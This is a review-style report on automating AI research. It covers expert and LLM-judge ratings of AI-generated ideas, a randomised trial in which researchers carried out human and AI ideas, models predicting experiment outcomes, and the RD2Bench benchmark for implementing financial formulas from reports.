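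A proposal that resembles no later paper could be ahead of its time, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review a sample without knowing who had written what. The experts rated the AI proposals below the 2026 papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This reverses the 2024 result, but it does not mean that models have become worse at forming ideas, because the human ideas in 2024 were quick and untested, while these were ideas researchers had chosen to pursue and publish. Several of the six models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are also among the smaller and cheaper in their families.

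### What scientists would pursue

The largest survey so far, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers fields outside computer science. The team invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate AI hypotheses about their own research. A language model extracted the puzzle and background from each preprint, leaving out the scientists' own hypotheses, and 26 models proposed answers. Each scientist received five of these and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they were to pursue it. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

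Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how probable they thought it was as on how novel or how feasible they thought it was. The NLP reviewers of 2024 cared mostly about novelty and excitement. The two groups work in different fields, but they were also asked different questions, and scientists may judge an idea more cautiously when they imagine spending their own time on it. The scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated those as less novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

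The models rarely proposed that an expected effect does not exist. Scientists did so in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did.

Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models were about as diverse as the authors' own. They measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted types of motive and method. The two results seem to conflict, but both can be true, because a model can apply the same types of motive and method to very different subjects.

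The survey cannot show whether the AI hypotheses were better or worse than human ones, because the scientists did not rate any human hypotheses. They also knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, and they could say they were willing to pursue an idea without committing to do so.

### Language models as judges

Experts can't feasibly read 4,000 ideas per topic, so most idea-generating systems rely on an LLM judge. Early evidence on such judges conflicted. Baek and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores correlated with people's at 0.64 for problems, 0.58 for methods and 0.49 for experiment designs, and considered this good enough to use the scores. Si and colleagues tested whether five LLM judges could tell the best quarter of their ideas from the worst, and the judges were right between 43.3% and 53.3% of the time, which is about chance level.

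In the 2026 survey, none of three LLM judges gave scores that correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any criterion. The judges gave nearly everything a fairly good score, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. The two judges for which Bao and colleagues report the comparison also favoured AI ideas. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36.

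Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer science papers and had models write alternatives from the same background. LLM judges rated the models' questions as more novel, but human experts preferred the papers' questions and found many of the models' questions too narrow.

Recent LLM judges agree with experts much better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, averaged over six criteria, and the scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59. For a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation was 0.43. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge built to score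 novelty. On 91 NLP ideas, its scores differed from an individual expert's by 1.70 points on average, and the experts' scores differed from one another by 1.73.

Stronger models therefore explain part of the conflict, since the survey's judges were from 2025. But a judge can agree well with experts on a set of AI ideas and still be biased towards AI ideas. If it added one point to the score of every AI idea, its correlation with the experts on those ideas would not change, and the bias would appear only if the sample also included human ideas. *InsightPro* tested Astra only on ideas that Astra had generated, so it does not show whether Astra has this bias.

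Another approach is to train a model on expert ratings so that it can judge ideas, as Bao and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. In 69% of pairs, the biology version picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel. Conference reviewers agreed with one another on 61% of pairs of papers, though that is a different task. A model trained this way learns what scientists currently like, which may include their preference for ideas close to their own.

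### What a rating measures

When experts rate an idea's novelty, they are judging how it compares with the existing literature. Someone could check that rating the same day, but the plagiarism study shows that careful reviewers often miss the relevant paper. Even a perfect literature search could not settle a rating of expected effectiveness, because that rating is a forecast of how well the idea will work.

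Experts find proposals harder to judge as the questions get closer to development. When two researchers rated the same ResearchAgent proposals, their scores correlated at 0.83 for the problem, 0.76 for the method and 0.67 for the experiment design. In *InsightPro*, both the experts and the LLM judges agreed least on whether an idea was sound.

A well-written but untested proposal can also seem better than one that has held up in an experiment. Li and Chen compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite of each. A judge that read only the final texts preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this.

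A rating measures how new and promising a proposal seems to a particular reader, given what that reader knows. Ratings help researchers decide what to try first, but they are weak evidence of what will work. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out some of the 2024 ideas, the scores of the AI ideas fell far more than those of the human ideas, and the original ratings mostly predicted the final ones poorly.

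## A randomised trial in which researchers carried out the ideas

In their trial, Si and colleagues gave 43 of the ideas from 2024 to researchers, who wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. People had written 19 of these ideas, and the Claude-based agent had generated the other 24. The paper came out in June 2025 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

### How the trial worked

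Each researcher named their preferred topics, and the team then randomly assigned them an idea on one of those topics. This let researchers work on something they understood but kept them from picking the most promising idea. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether a person or an AI had produced the idea.

The researchers had three months and averaged about 103 hours each. They submitted their code and a paper of at least four pages. They had to report every change to the experiments, and the team checked that the method stayed the same. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project. They scored the projects from 1 to 10, largely on the criteria that the 2024 reviewers had used for the proposals.

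One human idea was to make a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. In the proposal, one copy of a model decides whether a question touches the forbidden topic, a second answers harmless questions, a third deflects the rest, and a fourth checks each answer before the user sees it. The researcher who built the system wrote the prompts, improved them with a program that tests different wordings, and ran the system on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on questions about dangerous biology fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. Reviewers gave the project 5.3 overall, the highest score among eight randomly chosen examples that Si and colleagues published. On the review form, a 5 means just below the standard of a major conference.

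The two groups of ideas received similar treatment. Reviewers rated how faithfully the projects followed the proposals at 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and rated code quality at 3.58 out of 5 for both. Researchers given human ideas worked longer (113 hours versus 94), while those given AI ideas knew their topics slightly better. A larger concern is that 23 of the 66 participants never finished. One stopped because the idea was too vague and the rest stopped for personal reasons, but people with unpromising ideas may have been quicker to leave.

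### Scores before and after

The ideation–execution gap is the change in an idea's score between the written proposal and the finished project:

*gap = score after − score before*.

These are the averages, counting each idea once:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
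| **Human gap** | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| **AI gap** | −1.05 | −1.76 | −1.88 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria as proposals, but lower on all four once the projects were finished. Their final score for effectiveness was 4.13, between "mostly ineffective" (3) and "mixed results" (5) on the review form. The human ideas did little better, and a major conference would have rejected the average project in either group.

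### Why the drop is significant and the final difference is not

The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant on every criterion, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values for the final difference between the groups range from 0.175 to 0.586, so chance could easily explain it.

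Both results can hold because the tests measure different quantities. On effectiveness, the AI ideas led by 1.17 points before and trailed by 0.66 after. The difference between the two gaps adds these together:

*(6.00 − 4.83) + (4.78 − 4.13) ≈ 1.83*.

With 43 ideas of very uneven quality, a difference of 0.66 could be luck, but one of 1.83 is much less likely to be.

Another reason, according to Si and colleagues, is that comparing each idea with itself removes the differences in quality between ideas. That works only if ideas that score high before being carried out also tend to score high afterwards, and in their data there is almost no such tendency. For effectiveness, the two scores correlate at 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. The clearer result must therefore come mainly from the larger difference, nearly two-thirds of which existed before anyone had written any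 code. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas is −0.32, though a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance with only 24 ideas.

If each of the 181 reviews instead counts as a separate data point, the human ideas do significantly better on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, though still not on novelty. They also do better on soundness, which only the later reviewers scored.

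But reviews of the same project are not independent. If four reviewers read about the same failed experiment, all four will probably mark it down, and it is still only one failure. Suppose each project has *m* reviews and any two of them correlate at *r*. Then *n* reviews contain about as much information as

*n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

independent ones. The trial had about 4.2 reviews per project, so with a correlation of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, the 181 reviews would be worth about 92.

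The test on individual reviews was also one-sided: it looked only for lower AI scores, which halves the p-value when the difference lies in the expected direction. A one-sided test in the comparison by idea would lower its smallest p-value to about 0.09, which is still not significant. Counting each idea once is the sounder choice because Si and colleagues randomly assigned whole ideas. Counted that way, the AI ideas lost their lead, but the trial does not establish that they ended up worse than the human ones.

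### Possible reasons for the drop

The researchers might have made the AI ideas worse by changing them. They made about as many changes to AI ideas as to human ones, but of different kinds. They changed the measure of success 13 times across the 24 AI ideas, compared with 5 times across the 19 human ideas. For the human ideas, they more often had to supply the exact wording of a prompt.

In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. One of these ideas was to have a language model play roles from different cultures, with native speakers judging the results. A reviewer of the proposal had thought the use of native speakers could be a major contribution. Recruiting them would have taken too much time and money, so the researcher used an LLM judge, and a later reviewer criticised the project for having no human evaluation. However,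 when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the AI ideas' average losses rose slightly, to 1.92 points on effectiveness and 2.01 overall. If the experiment plan is part of the idea, an impractical plan is also a fault in the idea, even if the researcher changes the plan.

Reviewers also have more to criticise in a finished project. Before there were results, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One wrote that the value of an AI idea for reducing bias was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once there were results, nearly all reviewers considered them, and many noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics or high computing costs. A reviewer of one AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", found that it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

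Reviewers scrutinised the human ideas just as closely, though, and those ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed. Stricter reviewing can explain why overall scores fell in both groups. It can explain the larger drop for AI ideas only if the AI proposals had more hidden weaknesses or made bigger claims than the human ones.

The drop in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment cannot make a method less new. Reviewers may have recognised familiar methods more easily in a finished paper. They may also have lowered every score for a project that failed, which would fit the strong correlation (0.81) between changes in an idea's novelty score and changes in its overall score.

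### Regression to the mean

Some of the drop may be regression to the mean rather than an effect of carrying out the ideas. A score from a few reviewers depends on luck as well as the idea's quality, so ideas that scored high partly because they got generous reviewers will tend to score lower next time, even if the ideas haven't changed. This would affect the AI ideas more because they started with higher scores.

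The trial's sample seems, by chance, to have favoured the AI ideas. In the full 2024 study, Si and colleagues found the AI ideas only about 0.4 points ahead on expected effectiveness, but the lead was 1.17 points among the ideas that researchers went on to carry out.

A rough correction is to use the full study's averages as the starting point. The AI ideas then lose about 1.4 points on effectiveness and the human ideas about 0.3, which reduces the difference between the two losses from 1.83 to about 1.1. The correction has little effect on the result for novelty.

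If the two groups were really of equal quality, regression to the mean would bring their averages together but would not by itself push the AI ideas below the human ones. The AI ideas did end up lower, but that difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence against regression.

The design does not rule out regression to the mean. Random assignment decided which researcher got which idea but did not equalise the starting scores of the AI and human ideas. The team could have tested for regression by having new reviewers rescore the original proposals alongside the finished projects. Another option is to compare AI and human ideas that had similar starting scores. Because starting scores barely predict final ones, the result would probably be close to the unadjusted difference in final scores.

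### How far the result reaches

Like the 2024 ratings, the trial covers only ideas about prompting, which need little computing power and can be carried out within three months. The results might differ for ideas in other sciences, or for ideas that involve training a large model or collecting a lot of data. The AI ideas also came from a single agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how ideas from current models would compare.

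The weak correlation between the two sets of scores may stay relevant longer, because it holds for both human and AI proposals.

### Predicting results without doing the work

Researchers who could predict experimental results from a proposal could avoid spending 100 hours on an idea that fails. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can make such predictions. The researchers took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results and asked which method had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it search older papers. To keep the model from having seen the answers in training, they tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than its training data.

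The system chose correctly in 77% of these pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language models, it got 64.4% right, while a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. Using the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the experts' score to 60.0%. The experts had worked in the relevant areas but spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and the system's lead over the majority vote was only seven pairs.

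Without training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. The model was given each pair twice, in both orders, and got credit only if it chose the winner both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. Wen and colleagues describe the model's score as no better than guessing, which is too harsh under this scoring rule.

A trained model might also learn shortcuts, such as preferring the more complicated method. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest hundreds of possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 68.5% on pairs where the shortcut would pick the wrong method and 81.3% where it would pick the right one. The system therefore seems to rely on such shortcuts only slightly.

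The most relevant test used projects from the execution trial that were unpublished at the time. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat its baseline, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). The sample is too small to rule out guessing. If most of the ideas failed, a system that always chose the baseline would also have done well.

A much smaller model can learn the same task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, mostly to train Qwen3-8B. The trained model chose correctly in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, the best trained version got 67.5%, well above untrained GPT-4.1 but below the 77% of the earlier trained system. On leaderboards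 outside language processing, the trained versions scored between 41% and 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%, so much of what the small model had learned was specific to one field.

Current models predict the results of experiments fairly well without special training, at least when the experiments are small. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to working solutions for past machine-learning competitions. Five models then predicted the score after each change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the score change 82% of the time.

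Opus 5.5's predictions had an *R²* of 0.49, where 1 would mean that predicted and actual changes lie on a straight line and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Under a simple statistical model, a predictor's top-ranked idea beats the average idea by, on average, *√R²* times as much as the best idea does. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models. All five predicted changes that were too small.

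The task was easier than judging proposals for two reasons. The predictors saw the finished code as well as the idea, and the three strongest did worse without the code. A model had also proposed half the ideas because it predicted they would worsen the score, so a predictor could do well by making the same predictions. Those predictions were sometimes wrong. GPT-6 Astra suggested a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights in a program that identifies dog breeds, predicting that it would worsen the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a clearly worse score, but the change produced a large improvement. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some apparent errors may be due to noise in the training runs.

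Giving a model records of earlier experiments can improve its predictions more than switching to a stronger model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 real experiments on training and running language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank new changes by likely benefit and compared its ranking with the ranking by actual benefit. Across five settings, the average correlation between the two rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model could read earlier results from the same setting. In a comparison of 13 models in one setting, the weakest model with records ranked the changes better than the strongest model without them.

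Results from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73, and they can lead to wrong predictions. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had helped in most of the earlier experiments, so a simple program that copied the results of the most similar cases predicted an improvement. But the new setting already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Claude predicted almost exactly how much worse from the description alone.

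Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used such predictions in a research agent. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate solutions, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. On 20 machine-learning tasks, the average score after 24 hours rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 is the best published result. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748, if the extra computing time is not counted.

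In another version, the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing, and the score reached 0.729. Both versions matched the unguided agent's 24-hour score after about 15 hours. The pilots used part of the agent's 24 hours and slowed it at first, so the better choices came from doing some of the development early.

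## How much less development has been studied, and why

Yang and colleagues claimed in July 2024 that researchers had neglected development, but gave no figures. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provided a rough count. It listed papers about "AI Scientists", systems meant to form research ideas and test them, and sorted the papers by whether they included an implementation.

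### A count of about 34 papers

Papers without an implementation outnumbered those with one but had fewer citations, averaging 10.3 against 25.0. Zhu and colleagues infer that implementation must be hard, because researchers write fewer papers with one even though those papers get more attention.

The sample is small. Papers with an implementation had 325 citations in total and those without had 216. Dividing these totals by the average citations per paper gives about 13 papers with an implementation and 21 without. The appendix also lists 21 papers without one, but only 12 entries with one, including a paper that appears twice. If five papers moved from the larger group to the smaller, the majority would flip.

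Zhu and colleagues' count of papers with and without an implementation is arguably inconsistent. The group without one includes ResearchBench, a benchmark for forming hypotheses, but the count leaves out benchmarks of research code, although Zhu and colleagues discuss five of them elsewhere in the paper. The same group includes Google's AI co-scientist, which Si and colleagues cite as one of the few projects that tested an AI-generated idea or two in experiments. The citation averages are also fragile, because one famous paper can raise the average for a group of 13 papers, and that group includes The AI Scientist.

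The list starts in August 2024, a month after Yang and colleagues made their claim, so it cannot confirm what they said about earlier work. Up to December 2024, it has 15 papers without an implementation and 4 with one. From January to April 2025, it has 6 without an implementation and 8 with one, or 7 without and 8 with if ResearchBench is moved to March 2025, when it came out. At most, the count supports the claim that in late 2024 researchers published more systems that stopped at ideas or text than systems that ran experiments, and this was no longer true by the time the count appeared.

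### The argument that execution is the bottleneck

Zhu and colleagues mainly argue that execution is the fundamental bottleneck, and this argument does not depend on the count. Experts had already rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but an idea adds to knowledge only after someone has tested it. A system that cannot test its ideas reliably also cannot learn which of them were wrong.

Their best evidence is that models do much worse on research code than on short exercises and contest problems. By early 2025, leading models had nearly perfect scores on short programming exercises, and OpenAI's o3 ranked above 99.8% of human competitors on Codeforces, a contest site. On five benchmarks of research code, the best scores ranged from 17% to 56%. Programming skill was not enough because research code involves many files, long runs and repeated debugging, and models lose track of their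 work as a task gets longer. Misunderstanding the methods doesn't fully explain the low scores either. On a benchmark of algorithms from language-processing papers, agents mostly followed the logic of the algorithm, but the best agent's code passed the tests in only 39% of tasks.

The introduction wrongly gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild machine-learning papers from scratch, as 1.8%. Its overall score was 21.0%, and 1.8% was its score on the part of the test that checks whether the code runs successfully. Correcting the figure makes the failure smaller but does not remove it. Claude scored only 0.7% on matching the papers' results, so nearly all its points must have come from writing code rather than from getting results with it.

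Zhu and colleagues also had a language model review 28 papers written by five AI systems. Each system's papers averaged between 2.3 and 4.6 out of 10, where 6 is acceptable, and the model found experimental weaknesses in all 28. This is weaker evidence, because four of the researchers had helped build the reviewing model and because an experimental weakness can come from a bad plan as easily as from bad code. The model also raised concerns about novelty in 25 of the papers, so it criticised the ideas almost as often as the experiments.

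The last part of the argument explains why execution might stay difficult. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a reasoning problem takes about 250 seconds. For one cycle of research they add up the time for generating text, running experiments and studying the literature:

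*2,500 + 43,200 + 1,200 = 46,900 seconds*.

That is 13 hours, about 188 times as long, and 92% of it goes to the experiments. The 12 hours for experiments is an assumption, and some experiments take minutes. But in general, a model gets far less practice at research than at problems it can answer in a few minutes.

Even so, the argument does not establish that execution limits research more than ideas do. Suppose a share *p* of a system's ideas would work if properly tested, and the system properly tests a share *q* of its ideas. Each idea then yields *p × q* useful results on average. If *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.2, perfect execution would multiply the output by five, while perfect ideas would multiply it by twenty. Benchmarks of research code give a rough estimate of *q*. Novelty ratings are almost no help in estimating *p*, because a new idea can easily fail. The trial by Si and colleagues,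 which came out within weeks of this paper, provides better evidence about *p*. People did the coding in that trial, and the AI ideas still lost their lead.

Later evidence also suggests that coding is no longer the main bottleneck. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that its system's gaps were most obvious in stages that need scientific judgement, such as planning and evaluating results, rather than in pure coding. In one example, a system kept testing a hypothesis although its baseline performed 95% below the established level, which made any comparison meaningless. That is still a failure of development, but better programming alone would not fix it. By August 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues) had reported two projects in which agents did all the engineering without human help but produced papers that expert reviewers rejected.

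### Development under other names

Researchers were automating parts of development long before LLM agents. In automated machine learning, or AutoML, a program makes choices that engineers would otherwise make. *Autonomous Research Agents* traces this work from Auto-WEKA (2013), which chose a learning algorithm and its settings together, to Auto-sklearn (2015), which used results from earlier datasets, and then to programs that designed neural networks from 2017 onwards. These systems ran thousands of experiments without a person choosing each one. But they searched among options that people had defined in advance, using a score to compare them. They did not have to turn a written description of a method into code.

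Language models removed that restriction, and software engineers were the first to benefit. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in public code repositories. SWE-agent, a 2024 system for such repairs, only writes and runs code, yet *Autonomous Research Agents* includes it among its research systems. MLAgentBench, also from 2023, is even closer to research. It gives an agent one of 13 machine-learning tasks and lets it edit code, run experiments and use the results to try again. These tasks involve development by almost any definition, and MLAgentBench appeared nine months before Yang and colleagues' paper.

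They knew about this work and cited MLAgentBench, but gave two reasons for treating their own problem as different. Their agent has to decide which of many candidate methods to implement first, and the methods are new enough that no existing tool covers them. The second reason is stronger, because an agent in MLAgentBench can use any method that improves the score, whereas an agent implementing a published financial factor has to produce the values that its formula gives.

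Their claim about data-centric work is harder to defend as written. They also cite CAAFE, an LLM-based system that creates new features from existing data, which is data-centric development by their own definition. The claim was therefore already wrong about development in general. It is plausible in a narrower sense, because nobody seems to have studied by mid-2024 whether an agent can correctly implement data-building methods that other researchers have described.

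### Why ideas got more attention

Four explanations for the imbalance of 2024 seem likely, but the evidence for them is uneven.

**Cost** is the best documented. Si and colleagues write that carrying out ideas takes so much time and money that earlier studies tested only one or two. Their own trial shows how much. They paid researchers $20 an hour, for 103 hours on average, plus a bonus of $600 for finishing:

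*103 × $20 + $600 = $2,660 per project*,

*43 × $2,660 ≈ $114,000 for all the projects*.

A review of a finished project cost $50, so the same money would have paid for nearly 2,300 reviews. The projects cost more than that in total, because the team also reimbursed computing costs. The pay of $20 an hour was also low for people who had written about 15 papers on average. They probably accepted it because they could keep their projects and publish them later.

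This calculation explains why few teams paid people to test AI ideas, but not why few built agents to do it, since an agent can be far cheaper. Kong and colleagues put the cost of a paper by The AI Scientist at about $15. More ambitious projects cost more. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents $3,000 each in model credits, close to what Si and colleagues paid a person, though the agents spent less than half of it.

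**Computing time** is a partly documented reason why development has been studied less. Yang and colleagues name time and computing power among the main obstacles to scientific progress, but nobody has shown that these made researchers choose to study ideas instead. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions, in which an agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition. One attempt at all 75 can therefore take 1,800 processor-hours, and eight attempts 14,400, whereas a language model can score a written idea in seconds.

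**The need for ground truth** may be one reason development has been studied less, but this is an inference. To grade research code, someone must first establish the correct result. PaperBench, for example, breaks 20 papers into 8,316 separate requirements, or about 416 per paper. An expert can rate an idea without a reference answer, so a study of ideas is easier to start. Later studies of code are easier, because other teams can reuse a benchmark's reference answers, while every new batch of ideas needs new expert ratings. Kirgis and colleagues similarly describe automatic scoring as cheap to scale.

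**Weak models** are the most speculative explanation. An agent whose code keeps failing produces nothing to write a paper about, but even a weak model can produce a readable proposal. In 2024 most research code was too hard for the models. On SciCode, a set of programming problems written by scientists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 4.6% of the full problems. The timing also fits. In Zhu and colleagues' list, systems with an implementation caught up in early 2025, as models became better at coding. But low scores did not deter people who build benchmarks, because a task that models fail is useful to them. If weak models held the field back, they mainly delayed complete systems rather than the study of development as a whole.

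### The balance in 2026

Development in general is no longer less studied than idea generation. Kong and colleagues list 20 benchmarks for coding and experiments, 13 of them from 2025 or 2026, and 7 for generating ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents* lists 8 benchmarks for carrying out machine-learning research and 3 for ideas and hypotheses. Benchmarks released since then include *RECLAIM* (September 2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and *ARE-bench* (November 2026), which includes tasks such as setting up runs and checking code.

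Benchmark counts overstate the change somewhat, because code is easier to score than ideas and so attracts more benchmarks. The counts are closer for systems. Of the 24 working systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined in detail, 10 generate ideas, 15 write code and 17 run experiments. The survey lists forming hypotheses separately from generating ideas. If both count as forming ideas, 17 systems form ideas, 18 write code or run experiments, and 15 do both.

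Some researchers now make the opposite complaint. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) describes recent progress as "particularly pronounced in research execution" and calls for better tests of ideas. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), current systems handle execution well, and deciding what to run next is harder. Both teams have the same incentive that Yang and colleagues had in 2024, since one presents a benchmark for ideas and the other a system for choosing research directions. Kirgis and colleagues offer some independent support. Of the 15 evaluations and demonstrations in their selected list, 12 score agents against a fixed metric or rubric, and only 3 have people review open-ended research.

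Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOTA*, still describe the long cycle of implementing, replicating and debugging as the fundamental bottleneck in AI research. Their results suggest this bottleneck is easing. Their agents started from published papers and improved on the reported results of 105 of them, taking about five hours per paper. However, the team had selected papers with public, usable code and affordable experiments, which removes much of the difficulty of starting from a written description.

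Checking results is now the least developed part of the work. Of the 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 20 (83%) have public code, but only 9 (38%) provide seeds or execution traces. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so that a second run can make the same ones. A trace records what the model received, which tools it called and what came back. Without either, another researcher can run the code but may get a different result and be unable to tell why. The sample is small. The survey also did not test whether the published code works, so the share of systems with reproducible results may be even lower.

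The link between generating ideas and turning them into working code also remains weak. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark that estimates an idea's feasibility from the citations of related papers. But a heavily cited method may be useless for the step in question, and they found no check of these scores against experts' judgements of whether the steps would work.

The research boom has included less work on data-centric development than on other kinds. Kong and colleagues list 20 coding benchmarks, which cover software repairs, competitions, code for graphics processors, paper replication and the analysis of existing data. Building new data from a published method is not the stated focus of any of them, though agents may build features along the way, especially in the competitions.

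## RD2Bench: testing whether models can implement methods from reports and papers

*Towards Data-Centric Automatic R&D* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents RD2Bench as the first benchmark for automating data-centric research and development. The Microsoft team published it three months before calling development neglected in July 2024. A model is given a published method and must produce the numbers the method should give, so its score is evidence of how well it both reads and implements the method.

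The benchmark has two versions. A workshop paper, *RD2Bench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), used 11 financial formulas. The revised paper uses 27 and tests more models, but it leaves out some of the most informative scores.

### What the benchmark contains

In most of the tasks, a model has to compute a financial factor from a formula. The 27 formulas come from public financial reports, and experts sorted them by coding complexity into nine easy, nine medium and nine hard. The model has to pick its inputs from three kinds of data covering 2010 to 2022. Fundamental data describe a company's finances, such as its return on equity (profit divided by the shareholders' stake). Price-volume data give daily prices and the number of shares traded, and high-frequency data record trading within the day.

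Judging by their names, the 27 formulas are only nine distinct formulas in three variants each, such as "ROE_movement", "ROE_movement_10" and "ROE_movement_20".

The other six tasks are to implement published neural-network designs, three of them complete networks and three single layers. All six designs work on graphs, meaning data made of points and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

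According to *RD-Agent*, a Microsoft Research Asia article on the team's software, each task has a correct version that people wrote by hand. The annotators completed training, then a test case and an interview to check that they knew the field. They checked every annotation at least twice before a senior researcher and an applied scientist reviewed it together.

The annotators removed formulas that needed confidential data, were defined too vaguely to code, or contained factual errors. A benchmark with reference answers needs this filter, but a developer working from real reports has to spot such formulas without help. When Yang and colleagues later tested Co-STEER, their agent that learns from its own attempts, they restored some of this difficulty by mixing the 27 formulas with 13 that could not be implemented.

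### From a document to a file of numbers

The first step is extraction. A program converts the PDF to text, and the model picks out each method and the details needed to implement it, in a fixed format of labelled fields. Chen and colleagues grade the result with the F1 score,

*F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)*,

where precision *P* is the share of extracted items that are right and recall *R* is the share of the correct items that the model found.

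In the implementation step, the model gets a factor's formula and writes a Python program that computes it. One factor in the workshop version is the correlation over the past 20 trading days between a stock's average price and its turnover rate, the share of the company's stock that changes hands. The program has to load the right table, compute a value for every stock on every day, and save the values in a prescribed file layout.

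Chen and colleagues list four things that must all go right. The model has to extract the complete method, select the right data, code the logic correctly and save the result in the required form. Small failure rates add up quickly. If each part went right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would go right in only

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%*

of attempts.

RD2Bench says it evaluates all these operations as a whole, but it scores extraction and implementation separately. The implementation prompt already contains the formula, so a model that misread a report would lose points only for extraction.

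### What each measure catches

Each model made 20 independent attempts, without internet access or human feedback. The main scores therefore measure how well models write a program in one go, rather than how well agents do when they can read an error message and try again. The workshop paper mentions early trials in which models corrected their own work, with only marginal gains.

The benchmark splits what this report calls the execution rate into two measures. Execution is the share of attempts whose program runs without an error, and format is the share whose output has the right layout. A program that runs but gives a column the wrong name fails only on format.

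The other two measures compare the model's values with the reference. The correlation between the two usually falls when a program uses the wrong data or the wrong logic. Value accuracy is the share of values that are practically identical to the reference:

*accuracy = (number of values with |y\* − y| < 0.000001) / n*,

where *y\** is the model's value, *y* the reference value and *n* the number of values.

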